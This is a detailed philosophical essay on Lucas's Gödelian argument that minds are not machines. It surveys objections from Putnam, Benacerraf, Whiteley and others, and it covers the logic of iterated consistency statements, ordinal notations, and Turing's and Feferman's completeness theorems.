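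Whether this is an argument depends on what counts as the same machine. Suppose a program keeps a log of its errors, reads the log every night, and rewrites a table of settings that governs the next day's work. It has examined one of its own rules and changed it. Its underlying instructions, including the instruction to consult the table, have not changed, so most people would still call it the same program. Lucas would call it a different machine if it can now prove something new, because he identifies a machine with a formal system. But by that standard, a mathematician who comes to accept a new axiom has a different mind, since she now accepts sentences she did not accept before. By the everyday standard, both she and the program have stayed the same. Lucas applies the strict standard to the machine but the everyday one to the person.

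If a program gets no input and never retracts a sentence, then everything it will ever print belongs to one formal system T, including whatever it prints as a result of examining itself. If T is consistent, the program will never print G(T). To show that a mind is different, Lucas would have to show that a person's insights, taken together, do not form such a system. But that is the conclusion of his argument, so he cannot use it as a premise. He comes close to admitting this when he writes that the thesis is becoming "more a matter of conceptual analysis than mathematical discovery".

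Turing had compared minds to a nuclear pile, which does very little below a critical size and a great deal above it. Lucas concedes that a complex enough artefact might likewise begin to have a mind of its own, but says that "then it would cease to be a machine, within the meaning of the act." Its builders would have found a way of bringing minds into the world besides having children. In a 1996 talk, published as *The Gödelian Argument* (2003), he repeated that people might one day create "something of silicon with a mind of its own".

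It is hard to see which artefacts this could cover. For Lucas, a machine is anything whose operation as a whole follows from the operation of its parts, where each part is either determined or chooses at random among fixed options. A computer running a billion lines of code fits this description as well as one running ten. The longer program may be impossible to predict in practice, but the code and the input still fix what it does, and it still has a Gödel sentence. So complexity alone would never turn a computer into something else. Perhaps Lucas had in mind artefacts that work on some other principle, in which case the concession does not apply to computers. But he also writes that anything "not floored by the Goedel question" is for that reason not a Turing machine. If that is a definition, mechanism is false by definition and Gödel's theorem is not needed. Krajewski avoids this problem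 by defining a machine in advance as whatever works by steps that reduce to Turing's.

### What we can see

Most of the objections concern the premise that we can see that G(T) is true. Lucas credits the main one to two critics who raised it before his paper appeared. The logician Hartley Rogers did so in lecture notes of 1957, and the philosopher Hilary Putnam did so after Lucas explained the argument to him in Princeton.

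Gödel's proof yields only the conditional "if T is consistent, then G(T)", and T proves that conditional too. So Gödel's reasoning gives the person no advantage over the machine unless the person also knows that T is consistent.

Schwarz, in *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox*, gives a compact version of the argument in which the missing premise is easy to overlook. If a person is equivalent to a machine, the mathematical sentences she accepts and their consequences form a formal system, which has a Gödel sentence that it does not prove. Gödel's reasoning seems to show her that this sentence is true, so she accepts it, and the system contains it after all, which is a contradiction. But the reasoning leads her to the Gödel sentence only if she also assumes that everything she accepts is jointly consistent.

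Lucas writes that we see the truth of G(T) by "standing outside the system". Krajewski replies with the example of New Foundations, a set theory that W. V. Quine proposed in 1937. Its consistency was still an open question when Krajewski wrote. For more than eighty years, logicians could stand outside the system and construct its Gödel sentence, but they could not tell whether the sentence was true.

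### Lucas's reasons for trusting our own consistency

Lucas accepts that nobody can give an absolute proof that we are consistent. He thinks that we have other good reasons to assert it.

**Arguments from outside the system.** We can go outside T to prove Con(T), or argue for it informally. In his later papers Lucas cites Gerhard Gentzen, who proved in 1936 that PA is consistent, using a form of induction along an ordering longer than the natural numbers, which PA cannot justify. His proof shows that a mathematician who accepts it is not equivalent to PA. However, a program that lists the theorems of ZFC will also print Con(PA). A sensible mechanist will choose a system T that contains everything the mathematician accepts, including Gentzen's induction. If she could derive Con(T) from principles she accepts, T could derive it too, and T would be inconsistent. The Internet Encyclopedia of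 Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* says that we may be able to step outside PA, but it isn't clear that we can step outside ourselves. Lucas answered in 1961 that no system can fully capture our informal arguments. That may be true, but a mechanist denies it, and Gödel's theorem does not settle who is right.

Putnam later accused Lucas of confusing two statements. One is the everyday claim that mathematicians' methods will not lead them into contradiction. The other is the enormously complicated arithmetical sentence Con(T), where T is a formalization of those methods. Lucas denied confusing them and said that they were connected. They are, but only given the further premise that T really is a formalization of those methods. A machine could print "my methods are consistent" in plain English and still be unable to print Con(T), because it might have no way of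 telling that T describes its own methods. (Paul Benacerraf built a whole objection on the possibility that we are machines and do not know which.)

Lucas also holds that we have to assume our own consistency in order to think at all. He developed this claim in a 1976 reply to Anthony Hutton, who had argued on statistical grounds that a mind is very likely to hold contradictory beliefs. In the reply, reprinted as *This Gödel is killing me* (2003), Lucas compares the assumption to our belief that other people are conscious or that the future will resemble the past, and he calls it an act of faith. But we might have to assume our consistency and still be wrong. Lucas also needs it as a premise, because he cannot get to G(T) without it, and it is not clear that we have to assume it in that sense. A mathematician relies on her principles one at a time, as a proof requires them, and seldom if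 ever uses the premise that all of them together are consistent. PA also works without that premise.

In the same reply he points out that knowing something does not require being infallible. A traveller knows the time of the next train if he has looked it up, even though he hasn't ruled out a derailment. This is a reasonable account of knowledge, and Hutton was wrong if he thought that claiming to be consistent meant claiming to be infallible. But it does not help Lucas's argument. If a person is equivalent to a machine with system T, then asserting G(T) makes her inconsistent, however good her reasons seemed. Fallible reasons cannot rule out that she is such a machine, as the argument was meant to do.

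Putnam had suggested that we might be inconsistent machines. Lucas admits that everyone contradicts themselves sometimes, but he says "our inconsistencies are mistakes rather than set policies". When we notice a contradiction, we give up one side of it. He thinks an inconsistent machine would affirm both sides, and anything else as well.

An inconsistent system proves everything, but somebody who reasons by its rules may never come across the contradiction. Gottlob Frege published an inconsistent system of logic in 1893 and did not learn of the contradiction until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902. Although the system could prove that 0 = 1, Frege showed no sign in those nine years of being willing to assert it. So people's selectiveness about what they assert is evidence only that their principles contain no contradiction that is easy to find. In paraconsistent logics, a contradiction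 does not imply everything, so a machine that used one could be inconsistent and remain selective permanently.

Lucas adds that we are resolved to root out any inconsistency that appears. But we could have that resolve and still be inconsistent now. (Machines can drop faulty axioms too, though Lucas thought that this would not save them.) In the retrospect he considers the suggestion that we are machines with an inconsistency so deep that it would take a very long time to surface, and concedes: "Against this position the Gödelian argument can avail us nothing." He objects instead that mechanists who take this line have no right to argue for anything, because they have made all argument irrational. This seems much too strong, since a contradiction in one part of someone's thinking does not make the rest of it worthless. As Krajewski notes, mathematicians went on working normally in the ordinary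 areas of their subject when contradictions turned up in set theory around 1900.

Krajewski finds it very implausible that we are hopelessly inconsistent, and so do many others who reject Lucas's argument. Lucas was encouraged that his critics disagreed about where he had gone wrong. Some argue that we may be consistent machines without knowing it, and others that we may be inconsistent machines. Krajewski replies that Lucas has a problem whether we are consistent or not.

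### Taking the mechanist's word

From 1968 on, Lucas relied less on our insight into our own consistency and more on what his opponent has to admit. *Satan stultified* (2003), which first appeared in that year, discusses Putnam's reconstruction of the argument. In it, "I" stands for whoever is arguing with the mechanist:

1. If T is inconsistent, I am not T.
2. I can see that if T is consistent, then G(T) is true.
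3. If T is consistent, I can see that G(T) is true.
4. If T is consistent, T cannot produce G(T) as true.
5. So if T is consistent, I am not T.

Putnam objected that line 3 does not follow from line 2, since T might be consistent even if I cannot tell that it is. Lucas called this objection strong but answered that the mechanist supplies the missing premise. Anyone who claims that T is equivalent to a mind must also claim that T is consistent, and Lucas can then produce G(T). If no mechanist is available, Lucas can suppose that he is T. He then infers from his own consistency that T is consistent, and so arrives at G(T), which T does not prove.

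The version of Lucas's argument without a mechanist doesn't work, because T, like Lucas, can infer G(T) from the supposition that T is consistent. T cannot produce G(T) without relying on any supposition, but Lucas has not done that either.

The version with a mechanist depends on how much the mechanist knows. In his 1996 Oxford talk, Lucas describes it as a pair of university examinations. The first tests whether the mechanist's model is consistent, and the model fails if he cannot vouch for that. If he can, the model fails the second, because we now know that its Gödel sentence is true and that the model cannot produce it. Alternatively, Lucas asks the mechanist only whether the machine can prove its own Gödel sentence. If it can, it is inconsistent. If it can't, it leaves at least one sentence unproved, so it is consistent and the Gödel sentence is true.

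But the answer "no, it can't prove G(T)" amounts to G(T) itself, so a mechanist who gives it has told Lucas the sentence he was supposed to see for himself. Krajewski adds that a program could also play Lucas's part, since it only has to ask the question and draw one of two conclusions.

The logician Hao Wang protested that Lucas was asking too much, because no general method can determine whether a system is consistent. Lucas replied that this means only that we cannot always tell, and that a mechanist who doesn't know the answer hasn't prepared his case. But a mechanist doesn't have to know what his machine can prove. Suppose a neuroscientist has checked, cell by cell, that a program reproduces the workings of a certain mathematician's brain. She would have excellent grounds for claiming that the program is equivalent to the mathematician, yet she might have no idea whether everything the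 mathematician could come to accept about numbers is consistent. Her claim could be true even if nobody could give Lucas the guarantee of consistency he asks for.

### Krajewski's theorem

What happens to someone who plays Lucas's game as a general policy? Let M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on be a list of all the programs that print arithmetical sentences. A policy F takes the number n of a machine and replies with a sentence F(n). Krajewski makes three assumptions:

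- A program could carry out F.
- F gives a reply to every machine whose output is consistent. It may reply to others as well.
- If a machine's output is consistent, the reply to it is a sentence that the machine does not print.

The replies do not have to be Gödel sentences, or even true. Krajewski proves that they are inconsistent when taken together.

Suppose, for contradiction, that the replies are consistent. Since a program could carry out F, some machine Mₖ prints exactly the sentences that F gives as replies. The output of Mₖ is then consistent, so F must reply to Mₖ with a sentence that Mₖ does not print. But Mₖ prints every reply, so the replies must be inconsistent.

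A weaker policy would have to answer only those machines that print nothing false, but the same reasoning shows that at least one of its replies is false. Krajewski uses this second result against Penrose.

If the player always replies with the Gödel sentence, a single machine is enough to lead him into error. Leonhard Euler conjectured in the eighteenth century that four positive fifth powers never add up to a fifth power, and by 1961 nobody had found an exception. Let B be PA with one extra rule: if a line of a proof correctly states that four positive fifth powers add up to a fifth power, the next line may be 0 = 1. A program can check whether a proof follows this rule, so B is a formal system. In 1961 most people would have expected the rule never to apply, so a mechanist could honestly have vouched for B. Lucas would have replied with G(B).

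In 1966 L. J. Lander and T. R. Parkin found by a computer search that

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

So B proves 0 = 1, and with it every other sentence, including G(B). Some number k therefore codes a proof of G(B) in B, which anyone can confirm by calculation. But G(B) is equivalent to the statement that no number codes such a proof, so a player who replied with G(B) in 1961 had committed himself to a contradiction with no way of knowing it.

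Lucas could withdraw G(B) and say that B, being inconsistent, was never a model of his mind. He would be right, but withdrawing it would also show that he had not *seen* that G(B) was true. He had trusted that B was consistent, and he was wrong because of a fact about fifth powers.

To escape the theorem, Lucas has to deny that he follows a policy that a program could carry out, and he does. In the retrospect he distinguishes a fully specified argument, which a machine could go through, from a style of arguing that a person grasps and adapts to each new case. Krajewski replies that this assumes people have abilities no program has, which is what Lucas was trying to prove.

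### Whiteley's sentence

Lucas claimed that a conscious mind has no Achilles' heel. C. H. Whiteley disputed this in a reply also called *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962). He did not defend mechanism, but he thought Lucas's argument looked like "a kind of logical conjuring-trick". His counterexample is the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence", which everyone except Lucas can assert without difficulty. If Lucas asserts it, he is asserting that he cannot consistently do so. If he keeps quiet to stay consistent, the sentence is a truth he cannot assert.

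Lucas could accept that this makes other people different from him. But the sentence is a blind spot for him, as G(T) is for a machine, and nobody would conclude that he lacks a mind. Having such a blind spot is therefore not evidence of being a machine.

The two sentences differ, though. G(T) is a statement about numbers, and Gödel's construction gives it a definite meaning. Whiteley's sentence refers to itself directly and relies on the loose English phrase "consistently assert", so it may belong with "this statement is untrue", which Lucas thought we could dismiss as viciously self-referential. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Douglas Hofstadter raised a similar objection in 1981, and J. Martin and K. Engleman defended Lucas against him in 1990. An exact counterpart of G(T) for Lucas would require a formal system that captures what he can assert, and he denies that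 there is one. Whiteley's sentence gives no reason to think he is wrong about this, but it does undermine his claim that a mind can answer every question about itself just by being conscious.

### Idealized minds and machines

Koellner formulates mechanism as a claim about the mathematical output of an idealized mind and an idealized machine, because real machines wear out and have limited memories, and real people die, very few of them having ever stated a Gödel sentence. Lucas also idealizes both, and several critics have objected to this.

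David Boyer pointed out in 1983 that any person's lifetime output is finite, so a machine could reproduce all of it afterwards. Lucas answered that the question is whether a machine can copy "a living me", who could still do many different things. He is right that a recording of a life explains very little about how the person thought. Daniel Dennett objected in 1972 that people joke, make slips of the tongue and talk nonsense rather than go around uttering theorems. Lucas replied that a complete model of a person would have to include her arithmetic too. This is also a good reply, since a mismatch in arithmetic would be enough to refute the model.

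William Hanson raised the harder problem that some proofs may be too long or complex for a given person to produce. The Gödel sentence of a machine as complicated as a brain could also be too hard for anyone to work out. Lucas replied, following the philosopher Michael Dummett, that other mathematicians could help, and in 1996 he added that computers could too. But if Lucas can get help, so can the machine. Once the mathematicians announce G(T), a machine that accepts their announcements can print it as well. Lucas would say that he understands why G(T) is true and is not just taking their word for it. For that he still needs to know that T is consistent, and calculating G(T) does not establish this.

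Lucas's treatment of mistakes is a further idealization, and it matters more than unlimited time or memory. He sets aside a person's contradictions as one sets aside a machine's malfunctions. A malfunction is a departure from the machine's program, so the program determines which errors to ignore. Lucas has no such independent standard for a person, and he counts a contradiction as a mistake because it is a contradiction. This makes an idealized mind consistent by definition, but it does not show whether the principles that actual mathematicians rely on are consistent.

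## Adding the missing sentence again and again

A mechanist who has lost Lucas's game can build a machine that adds its own missing sentence, then the next one, and so on. In 1961 Lucas discussed such a machine, with what he called a "Goedelizing operator". The machine could instead add consistency statements, since T proves that G(T) and Con(T) are equivalent.

### The Gödelizing machine

Stage 0 is PA. Stage 1 adds the axiom Con(PA), stage 2 adds a sentence stating that stage 1 is consistent, and so on. If PA is sound, Con(PA) is true, so stage 1 is sound too. Stage 1's consistency statement is therefore also true, which makes stage 2 sound, and the same reasoning covers every later stage. Each stage after stage 0 proves a never-halts sentence that the previous stage could not.

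Stage ω combines the axioms of all the finite stages. To count as a formal system, it needs a program that can test whether a given sentence is an axiom. The program can write out the consistency statements in order. Each contains a description of the previous stage, so they keep getting longer, and the program can stop once they are longer than the given sentence. Stage ω is also consistent, because a proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many axioms and would already be a proof in some finite stage. So the second incompleteness theorem applies, and stage ω does not prove its own consistency.

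Stage ω includes infinitely many consistency statements, but not its own. Its own is equivalent to "for every n, stage n is consistent". Stage ω proves this separately for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, but it does not prove the general statement.

The machine can add that sentence too, which gives stage ω + 1. It can go on to ω + 2, ω + 3 and so on, combine all these stages at ω·2, and continue from there.

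For all this to work, the starting system must be more than consistent. Feferman (1995), in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, gives the example of PA plus ¬Con(PA), which is consistent if PA is. If a machine starts with this system and adds the statement that the system is consistent, the new axiom implies Con(PA), because any contradiction in PA would also be a contradiction in the larger system. But the system already contains ¬Con(PA), so the machine has made itself inconsistent at the first step by adding a true sentence. This does not happen if the starting system is 1-consistent, meaning that it never falsely proves that a program halts.

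### Names for the stages

The labels 0, 1, 2, …, ω, ω + 1, …, ω·2, …, ω² and so on are ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. They are well-ordered, meaning that every non-empty collection of them has a first member. This justifies trusting the later stages. If any stage were unsound, there would be a first unsound one. But that stage would contain only PA's axioms and statements that earlier, sound stages are consistent. These are all true, so the stage would be sound, which is a contradiction. If the labels could descend forever, there might be no first unsound stage, and the argument would fail.

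A sentence of arithmetic cannot contain an ordinal, so it has to use a name for one. To state that stage ω is consistent, the sentence must describe the axioms of stage ω, which it does with a program that lists them. Infinitely many programs list the same axioms, but PA may be unable to prove that two such programs have the same output. The resulting consistency statements can differ in strength. The simple recipe above therefore does not determine what stage ω + 1 is, as Walsh (2021) points out in *On the hierarchy of natural theories*.

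Stephen Kleene's standard system of ordinal notations uses numbers as names:

- The number 1 names the ordinal 0.
- If a names an ordinal, then 2ᵃ names the next one. So 2, 4, 16 and 65,536 name the ordinals 1, 2, 3 and 4.
- Suppose that program number e, given 0, 1, 2 and so on, prints names of larger and larger ordinals, each name building on the one before. Then 3·5ᵉ names the first ordinal after all of them.

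Every finite ordinal has exactly one name, but ω has infinitely many. One program might print the names of 0, 1, 2, 3, … and another those of 0, 2, 4, 6, …, and each gives a different name for ω.

Checking that a number names an ordinal is much harder than checking that it has the form 3·5ᵉ, because program e must halt on every input and every number it prints must itself name an ordinal, which may depend on further programs. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger show in *Feferman's completeness theorem* (2024) that for every sentence of arithmetic, there is a program that computes an ordering of numbers which is a well-order exactly if the sentence is true. A general method for recognising well-orders would therefore settle every question in arithmetic.

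No program can print a name for every ordinal that has one, either. Suppose a program prints only genuine names. Another program can lay the corresponding well-orders end to end and add one more element. The result is a well-order longer than any on the list, and it has a name too, so the first program missed an ordinal.

### Turing's completeness theorem

In *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939), Turing asked whether systems built up in this way eventually settle every problem. He found that they prove every true never-halts sentence surprisingly early. For each such sentence, there is a name for ω + 1 such that the stage with that name proves it.

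This looks like a way around Gödel, but it depends on a trick, which we can carry out with Goldbach's conjecture.

1. Write a program N that, given n, checks whether every even number from 4 to n is a sum of two primes. If so, N prints the name of the ordinal n. If not, it prints the name for the stage immediately after the one that N itself is meant to label. (The diagonal construction lets a program refer to its own code.)
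2. If the conjecture is true, N prints the names of 0, 1, 2 and so on, so it gives a name for ω.
3. If the conjecture is false, the system labelled by N includes the system one stage later, which states that the system labelled by N is consistent. The system labelled by N then proves its own consistency, so it is inconsistent.
4. PA can reproduce step 3. It therefore proves that if the system labelled by N is consistent, Goldbach's conjecture is true.
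5. The next stage adds the axiom that the system labelled by N is consistent, so it proves Goldbach's conjecture.

The proof gives us no information about even numbers. It doesn't use the consistency statements for the finite stages. If the conjecture is false, step 5 still produces a "proof" of it, in an inconsistent system. To trust the proof, we would have to know that N names ω, which means knowing that N never finds an exception to Goldbach's conjecture.

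Turing wrote that his completeness theorem "as usual is of no value", because anyone who used it to prove Fermat's last theorem would be assuming that Fermat's theorem is true by accepting that a certain formula names an ordinal.

Turing had also considered measuring the depth of a theorem by the ordinal needed to prove it. This fails for never-halts sentences because, by his own result, ω + 1 is always enough. It does work in many cases if one fixes a standard set of names for the ordinals in advance. Lev Beklemishev used such names to count how many times one must add consistency statements to a weak arithmetic to get all the never-halts sentences that a given system proves. For PA the answer is ε₀, the first ordinal after ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. For PA plus Con(PA) it is ε₀·2. But Walsh notes that nobody has precisely defined a "natural" name, so one can't yet even state as an exact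 conjecture that natural names suffice for every true never-halts sentence.

### Feferman's theorem

Turing hoped to go beyond never-halts sentences to those of the form "for every x there is a y such that …", where a program can check the rest. An example is the twin prime conjecture, that beyond every number there is a pair of primes that differ by 2. Feferman proved in 1962 that adding consistency statements cannot establish every true sentence of this form. Adding local reflection, which consists of the sentences "if the previous stage proves A, then A", cannot do so either.

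However many stages one adds, everything they prove already follows from PA together with every true never-halts sentence. This collection contains every true consistency statement. It also proves every instance of local reflection, "if the stage proves A, then A", for any stage whose theorems follow from it. If the stage proves A, then A follows from the collection, and so does the conditional. If the stage does not prove A, the statement that it doesn't is a true never-halts sentence, so the conditional follows again. Gödel's construction, adapted to the collection, gives a true sentence of Turing's form that does not follow from it, so no stage proves that sentence.

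Uniform reflection, which turns "provable for every n" into "true for every n", is stronger. Feferman proved that adding it repeatedly makes every true sentence of arithmetic provable at some stage, under some name for that stage. According to *Reducing ω-model reflection to iterated syntactic reflection* (2021), his proof uses stages of reflection to imitate the infinite rule of inference that derives "A(n) for every n" from A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on.

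His proof is notoriously difficult, but Pakhomov and colleagues found a much simpler one. Let A be any sentence of arithmetic.

1. Construct an ordering L that a program can compute and that is a well-order exactly if A is true.
2. Show that PA proves A if it may also use induction along L. This is complete induction with the points of L in place of the numbers.
3. Add uniform reflection stage by stage, with the points of L as labels and one extra point at the end. Show that the final system proves induction along L, and therefore proves A.

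Löb's theorem gives a neat proof of step 3. Let θ be the claim that the system at any point a proves induction up to each earlier point b. By Löb's theorem, it is enough for PA to derive θ from the assumption that PA proves θ. On that assumption, PA proves that the system at b proves induction up to every c before b. The system at a has reflection for the system at b, so it proves induction up to every such c. Induction up to b follows immediately.

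None of the three steps assumes that A is true, so the same construction can give a system that proves "there are only finitely many primes", or any other falsehood. In that case L is not a well-order, and the system is unsound. Feferman's theorem therefore has the same limitation as Turing's, because knowing that the labels are good amounts to knowing that A is true.

Feferman's construction used ordinals as large as ω^(ω^(ω+1)). Pakhomov and colleagues show that ordinals below ω^ω are enough, and that no smaller bound works for every sentence. If we allow any well-order that a program can compute, not only Kleene's names, a well-order of length ω + 1 is enough for the twin prime conjecture, if it is true. Some other true sentences of the same form need such a well-order to be longer than ω. For any true never-halts sentence, a finite well-order of this kind is enough, because the description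 of even a finite ordering can encode a truth.

We could choose the names once and for all by fixing a path, instead of picking one to suit each sentence. A path contains one name for every ordinal that has a name, with each name building on the earlier ones. Feferman showed that along some paths uniform reflection proves every truth of arithmetic. But Walsh notes that identifying such a path is harder than identifying the arithmetical truths themselves. Feferman and Clifford Spector also found paths that miss some true never-halts sentences. No single name is enough, because the system it labels is a formal system with its own Gödel sentence.

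### Who runs out first?

These theorems bear on an exchange between Lucas and the statistician I. J. Good. Good argued in 1967 that a person who outdoes one computer proves little. If he can explain how to improve on it, a second computer could carry out the improvement, and if he cannot, he has not made his case. In his rejoinder, reprinted as *Human and Machine Logic* (2003), Lucas conceded that a contest over who can go further would end in a draw. But he insisted, as in his reply to Turing, that he had proposed a matching game, so a second machine's success would not make up for the first one's failure.

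Lucas argued in 1961 that even an infinite set of added axioms must come from "some finite rule", and that a mind can take this rule into account and find another true sentence the system cannot prove. Good, and later Hofstadter in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), replied that people cannot keep doing this forever, because no program can name every ordinal, so each new kind of name takes fresh ingenuity, and at some point a person will not have enough.

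David Lewis made a related objection in 1969 about "Lucas arithmetic", his name for PA plus everything one can get by repeatedly adding true consistency statements. Even if no machine can produce all of it, Lewis saw no reason to think that Lucas can. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lucas answered that to refute a particular machine, he needs only one sentence that the machine cannot produce.

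One sentence is indeed enough, but Lucas has to know that it is true. Suppose the mechanist names a machine whose system is T, and T is consistent. Con(T) is then a true never-halts sentence, so by Turing's theorem, Lucas can reach it at stage ω + 1 under a suitable name. He never has to go beyond that stage, whatever the machine, and the name is easy to write down. But to use the name, he has to know that it names an ordinal, which it does only if T is consistent. Even with the whole hierarchy of ordinals, then, he still needs to know that T is consistent, as he did in his original argument.

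The same goes for his remark about finite rules. Someone who knows that a rule produces only sound systems can go one step further than the rule. But a person can know the rule without knowing that everything it produces is sound. Turing's program N, for example, is a short, finite rule, and nobody yet knows whether it is safe to go beyond it.

But Good and Hofstadter have not shown that people run out of names for ordinals. Their theorem is about programs, so it applies to a person only if some program can do whatever she does in naming ordinals, which Lucas denies. Hofstadter thought that only someone with a mystical turn of mind would believe that a human could go on forever. He may be right, but that is a judgment about plausibility and doesn't follow from the theorem. Real people die, so they certainly do run out, but Lucas's argument sets mortality aside. The mechanist also has to describe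 the machine, so Lucas never needs to invent a name from nothing.

So neither side has shown how far an idealized person can go. This is worse for Lucas, because he claims to refute mechanism, while his critics only need to show a gap in his argument.

### A machine that extends itself

A program could start with PA and add a new consistency statement every day. Each day it could prove something it could not prove the day before, and if PA is sound, it would never prove anything false. This is real progress, and the program makes it without outside help. But the instruction to keep adding statements was there from the start, and everything the program will ever prove belongs to stage ω. It will never prove that stage ω is consistent. If the programmer tells it to add that statement as well and carry on, there will be a later stage whose consistency it cannot prove.

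Logicians have studied a cautious way for the program to decide for itself how far to go, called an autonomous progression. It may use an ordinal as a label only after an earlier stage has proved that the ordinal's name gives a well-order, so the program does not have to take any new label on trust. Each stage may justify labels for many more stages. In the 1960s Feferman and Kurt Schütte independently worked out how far this process can go when its systems cover sets of numbers as well as numbers. It goes a very long way, but it stops at an ordinal now called Γ₀. A short program can compute a well-order of that length, but no stage of the process proves that it is a well-order.

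Even here, the earlier stages justify only the labels. Each step also adds a statement that the previous system is consistent, or that whatever it proves is true, and a consistent system cannot prove either of these about itself. A program that waited for such a proof could move only to a weaker system at each rewrite. The program can instead add the statement without proof, which takes one line of code. But it would run the same line if it had started from PA plus ¬Con(PA), where the first addition would make the system inconsistent.

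## Whether a machine can know its own program

To state that a system is consistent, a program needs a description of the system. If the system consists of the program's own output, the program needs a description of itself. A program can easily have its own complete text, and Gödel's theorem does not prevent this. The limit set by the theorem applies at a later step.

### A program that contains its own text

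Suppose a clerk receives this instruction:

Write out the following text, then write it again in quotation marks: "Write out the following text, then write it again in quotation marks:"

An instruction can produce a copy of itself without containing one if it uses the same words twice, once as an order and once as a quotation. Anyone who obeys such an instruction writes out the instruction itself. Self-printing programs work the same way. One part stores a text as data, and the other part prints that text twice, once as data and once as commands.

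A program can also rebuild its text in memory without printing it, and then do something else with it. Stephen Kleene proved the general result, the recursion theorem, in 1938. If all programs are numbered, then for any computable function f that turns each program number into a program number, there is a number n such that program n does exactly what program f(n) does. One such program reconstructs its own text, works out its number n from that text, computes f(n), and then runs program f(n).

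Gödel's theorem does not stop a program from examining, changing or reasoning about its own rules. A program can count its own lines, or look through its rules for a faulty one and replace it. If it prints arithmetical sentences and never retracts one, it can work out the formal system T that its output belongs to. It can also write down Con(T) and G(T) and prove that the first implies the second.

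A problem arises when a program's axioms include a statement of its own consistency. Let program p print every consequence of PA plus one extra axiom, which states that p never prints 0 = 1. The recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists. The system proves its own consistency, so by the second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent, and p will eventually print 0 = 1. Adding Con(PA) instead would have been harmless, because it asserts the consistency of PA alone and not of the enlarged system.

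### Benacerraf's objection

In a 1967 essay, reprinted as *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (2003), the philosopher Paul Benacerraf examines what a person would have to know about her program for Lucas's argument to work. He begins by pointing out that Gödel's theorem has no philosophical consequences by itself. It can show that several philosophical claims are not all true, but deciding which to give up requires further argument.

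Lucas, in his reply, lists the claims that Benacerraf finds to be in conflict. Let W be a program that prints sentences. Put in the first person, and slightly simplified, they are:

- W's output includes basic arithmetic, and I can prove that it does.
- I can prove everything that W prints, and I can prove that this is so.
- W prints everything that I can prove.

Whatever I can prove is true, so the second claim lets me prove that W's output is consistent. By the third claim, W prints the sentence stating this. But by the first claim, Gödel's second theorem applies to W, so if W prints that sentence, its output is inconsistent. Lucas concludes that the third claim is false, and therefore that mechanism is false. Benacerraf points out that we could instead give up half of the second claim. W might print exactly what I can prove, even though I cannot prove that everything it prints is something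 I can prove. So the argument shows at most that if I am a machine, I cannot know both which machine I am and that it is sound.

In Crispin Wright's version of this conclusion, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, either no formal system captures all human arithmetical ability, or no human being can comprehend the axioms of one that does. "Comprehend" is misleading, because a person could understand every symbol in the axioms without knowing that they describe her own mathematics, or that they are all true.

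Benacerraf also accuses Lucas of using "prove" in two senses. Gödel's theorem shows that the machine, which Benacerraf calls Maud, cannot derive her Gödel sentence from her axioms by her rules, but Lucas cannot do that either. Lucas has an informal argument for the sentence, and perhaps Maud can produce informal arguments too. Lucas answers that because Maud is a machine, her program governs her informal arguments as well as her formal ones, so everything she puts forward as true belongs to some formal system. He will use that system's Gödel sentence. This is a good answer, but it leaves open whether he could know that system to be sound.

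Lucas has two main replies to the suggestion that we are machines but don't know which ones. The first is that the suggestion is empty. If a mechanist tells him that he is a machine but can only answer "yourself" when he asks which one, Lucas has learned nothing. But the suggestion makes a definite claim, that some program prints exactly the arithmetical sentences a person could ever prove. This claim has content because, if it is true and the person proves only truths, there are questions about whole numbers that she can never settle.

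His second reply is that the mechanist's position is ω-inconsistent. A position is ω-inconsistent if it implies that some number has a certain property, while each particular number can be shown not to have it. PA plus ¬G(PA) is an example. The mechanist says that some program is equivalent to Lucas, but Lucas can show that any program the mechanist names is not equivalent to him.

Lucas assumes that once he knows which program the mechanist means, he can check whether he could prove everything it prints. To do that, he would at least have to recognise that its output is consistent. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, points out that someone who could tell of every system whether it is consistent would also know, of every program, whether it is true that it never halts. No program can do that, so anyone who claims this ability has already assumed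 that they are not a machine. Without it, Lucas can show only that he could never know of a particular program both that it matches him and that it is sound, and the program may still match him.

### Learning one's program from outside

Perhaps a person could find out which program she is by having her brain examined. She believes that her reasoning is sound. If she learns from the examination that the system F captures all of it, she can infer that F is sound, and therefore that G(F) is true. But F does not prove G(F), so has she shown that she isn't F?

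Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, answers that the laboratory has changed the game. F was supposed to capture what she could establish by reasoning alone, and she has now used a further source of information, her senses. There is no contradiction in F's being able to establish its own consistency with outside help. A computer running her program could likewise read the laboratory's report and draw the same conclusion. There would be a contradiction only if she could discover that she is F using nothing but the resources of F, and Chalmers sees no reason to think that introspection could tell anyone which formal system she is. (Penrose later tried to derive a contradiction from the mere supposition "I am F", which would threaten this answer too.)

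Gödel held a similar view. In 1972 he summarized his position for Hao Wang in a sentence that Krajewski quotes. He said that a theorem-proving machine equivalent to human mathematical intuition might exist, and that people might even discover it empirically, but that nobody could *prove* it was equivalent, or even that it yielded only correct theorems about numbers. In the laboratory case, likewise, a brain scan can be mistaken, so a belief in F's consistency based on the scan is no more certain than the scan.

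In 1941 Emil Post, one of the founders of the theory of computation, argued that incompleteness shows only that "man cannot construct a machine which can do all the thinking he can", not that "man is not a machine". Even this conclusion is too strong, since someone might build such a machine by copying a brain.

### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel set out most of this in his 1951 Gibbs lecture, ten years before Lucas's paper, but the lecture was not published until 1995. In it he distinguishes objective mathematics, which consists of all true mathematical propositions, from subjective mathematics, which consists of those that a human mind could in principle prove. His theorem shows that no sound formal system contains all of objective mathematics.

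Gödel draws only a conditional conclusion about subjective mathematics. If someone claims to see with mathematical certainty that a system's axioms and rules are correct, and also claims that they contain all of his mathematics, he contradicts himself. He must then also see that the system is consistent, which the system does not prove.

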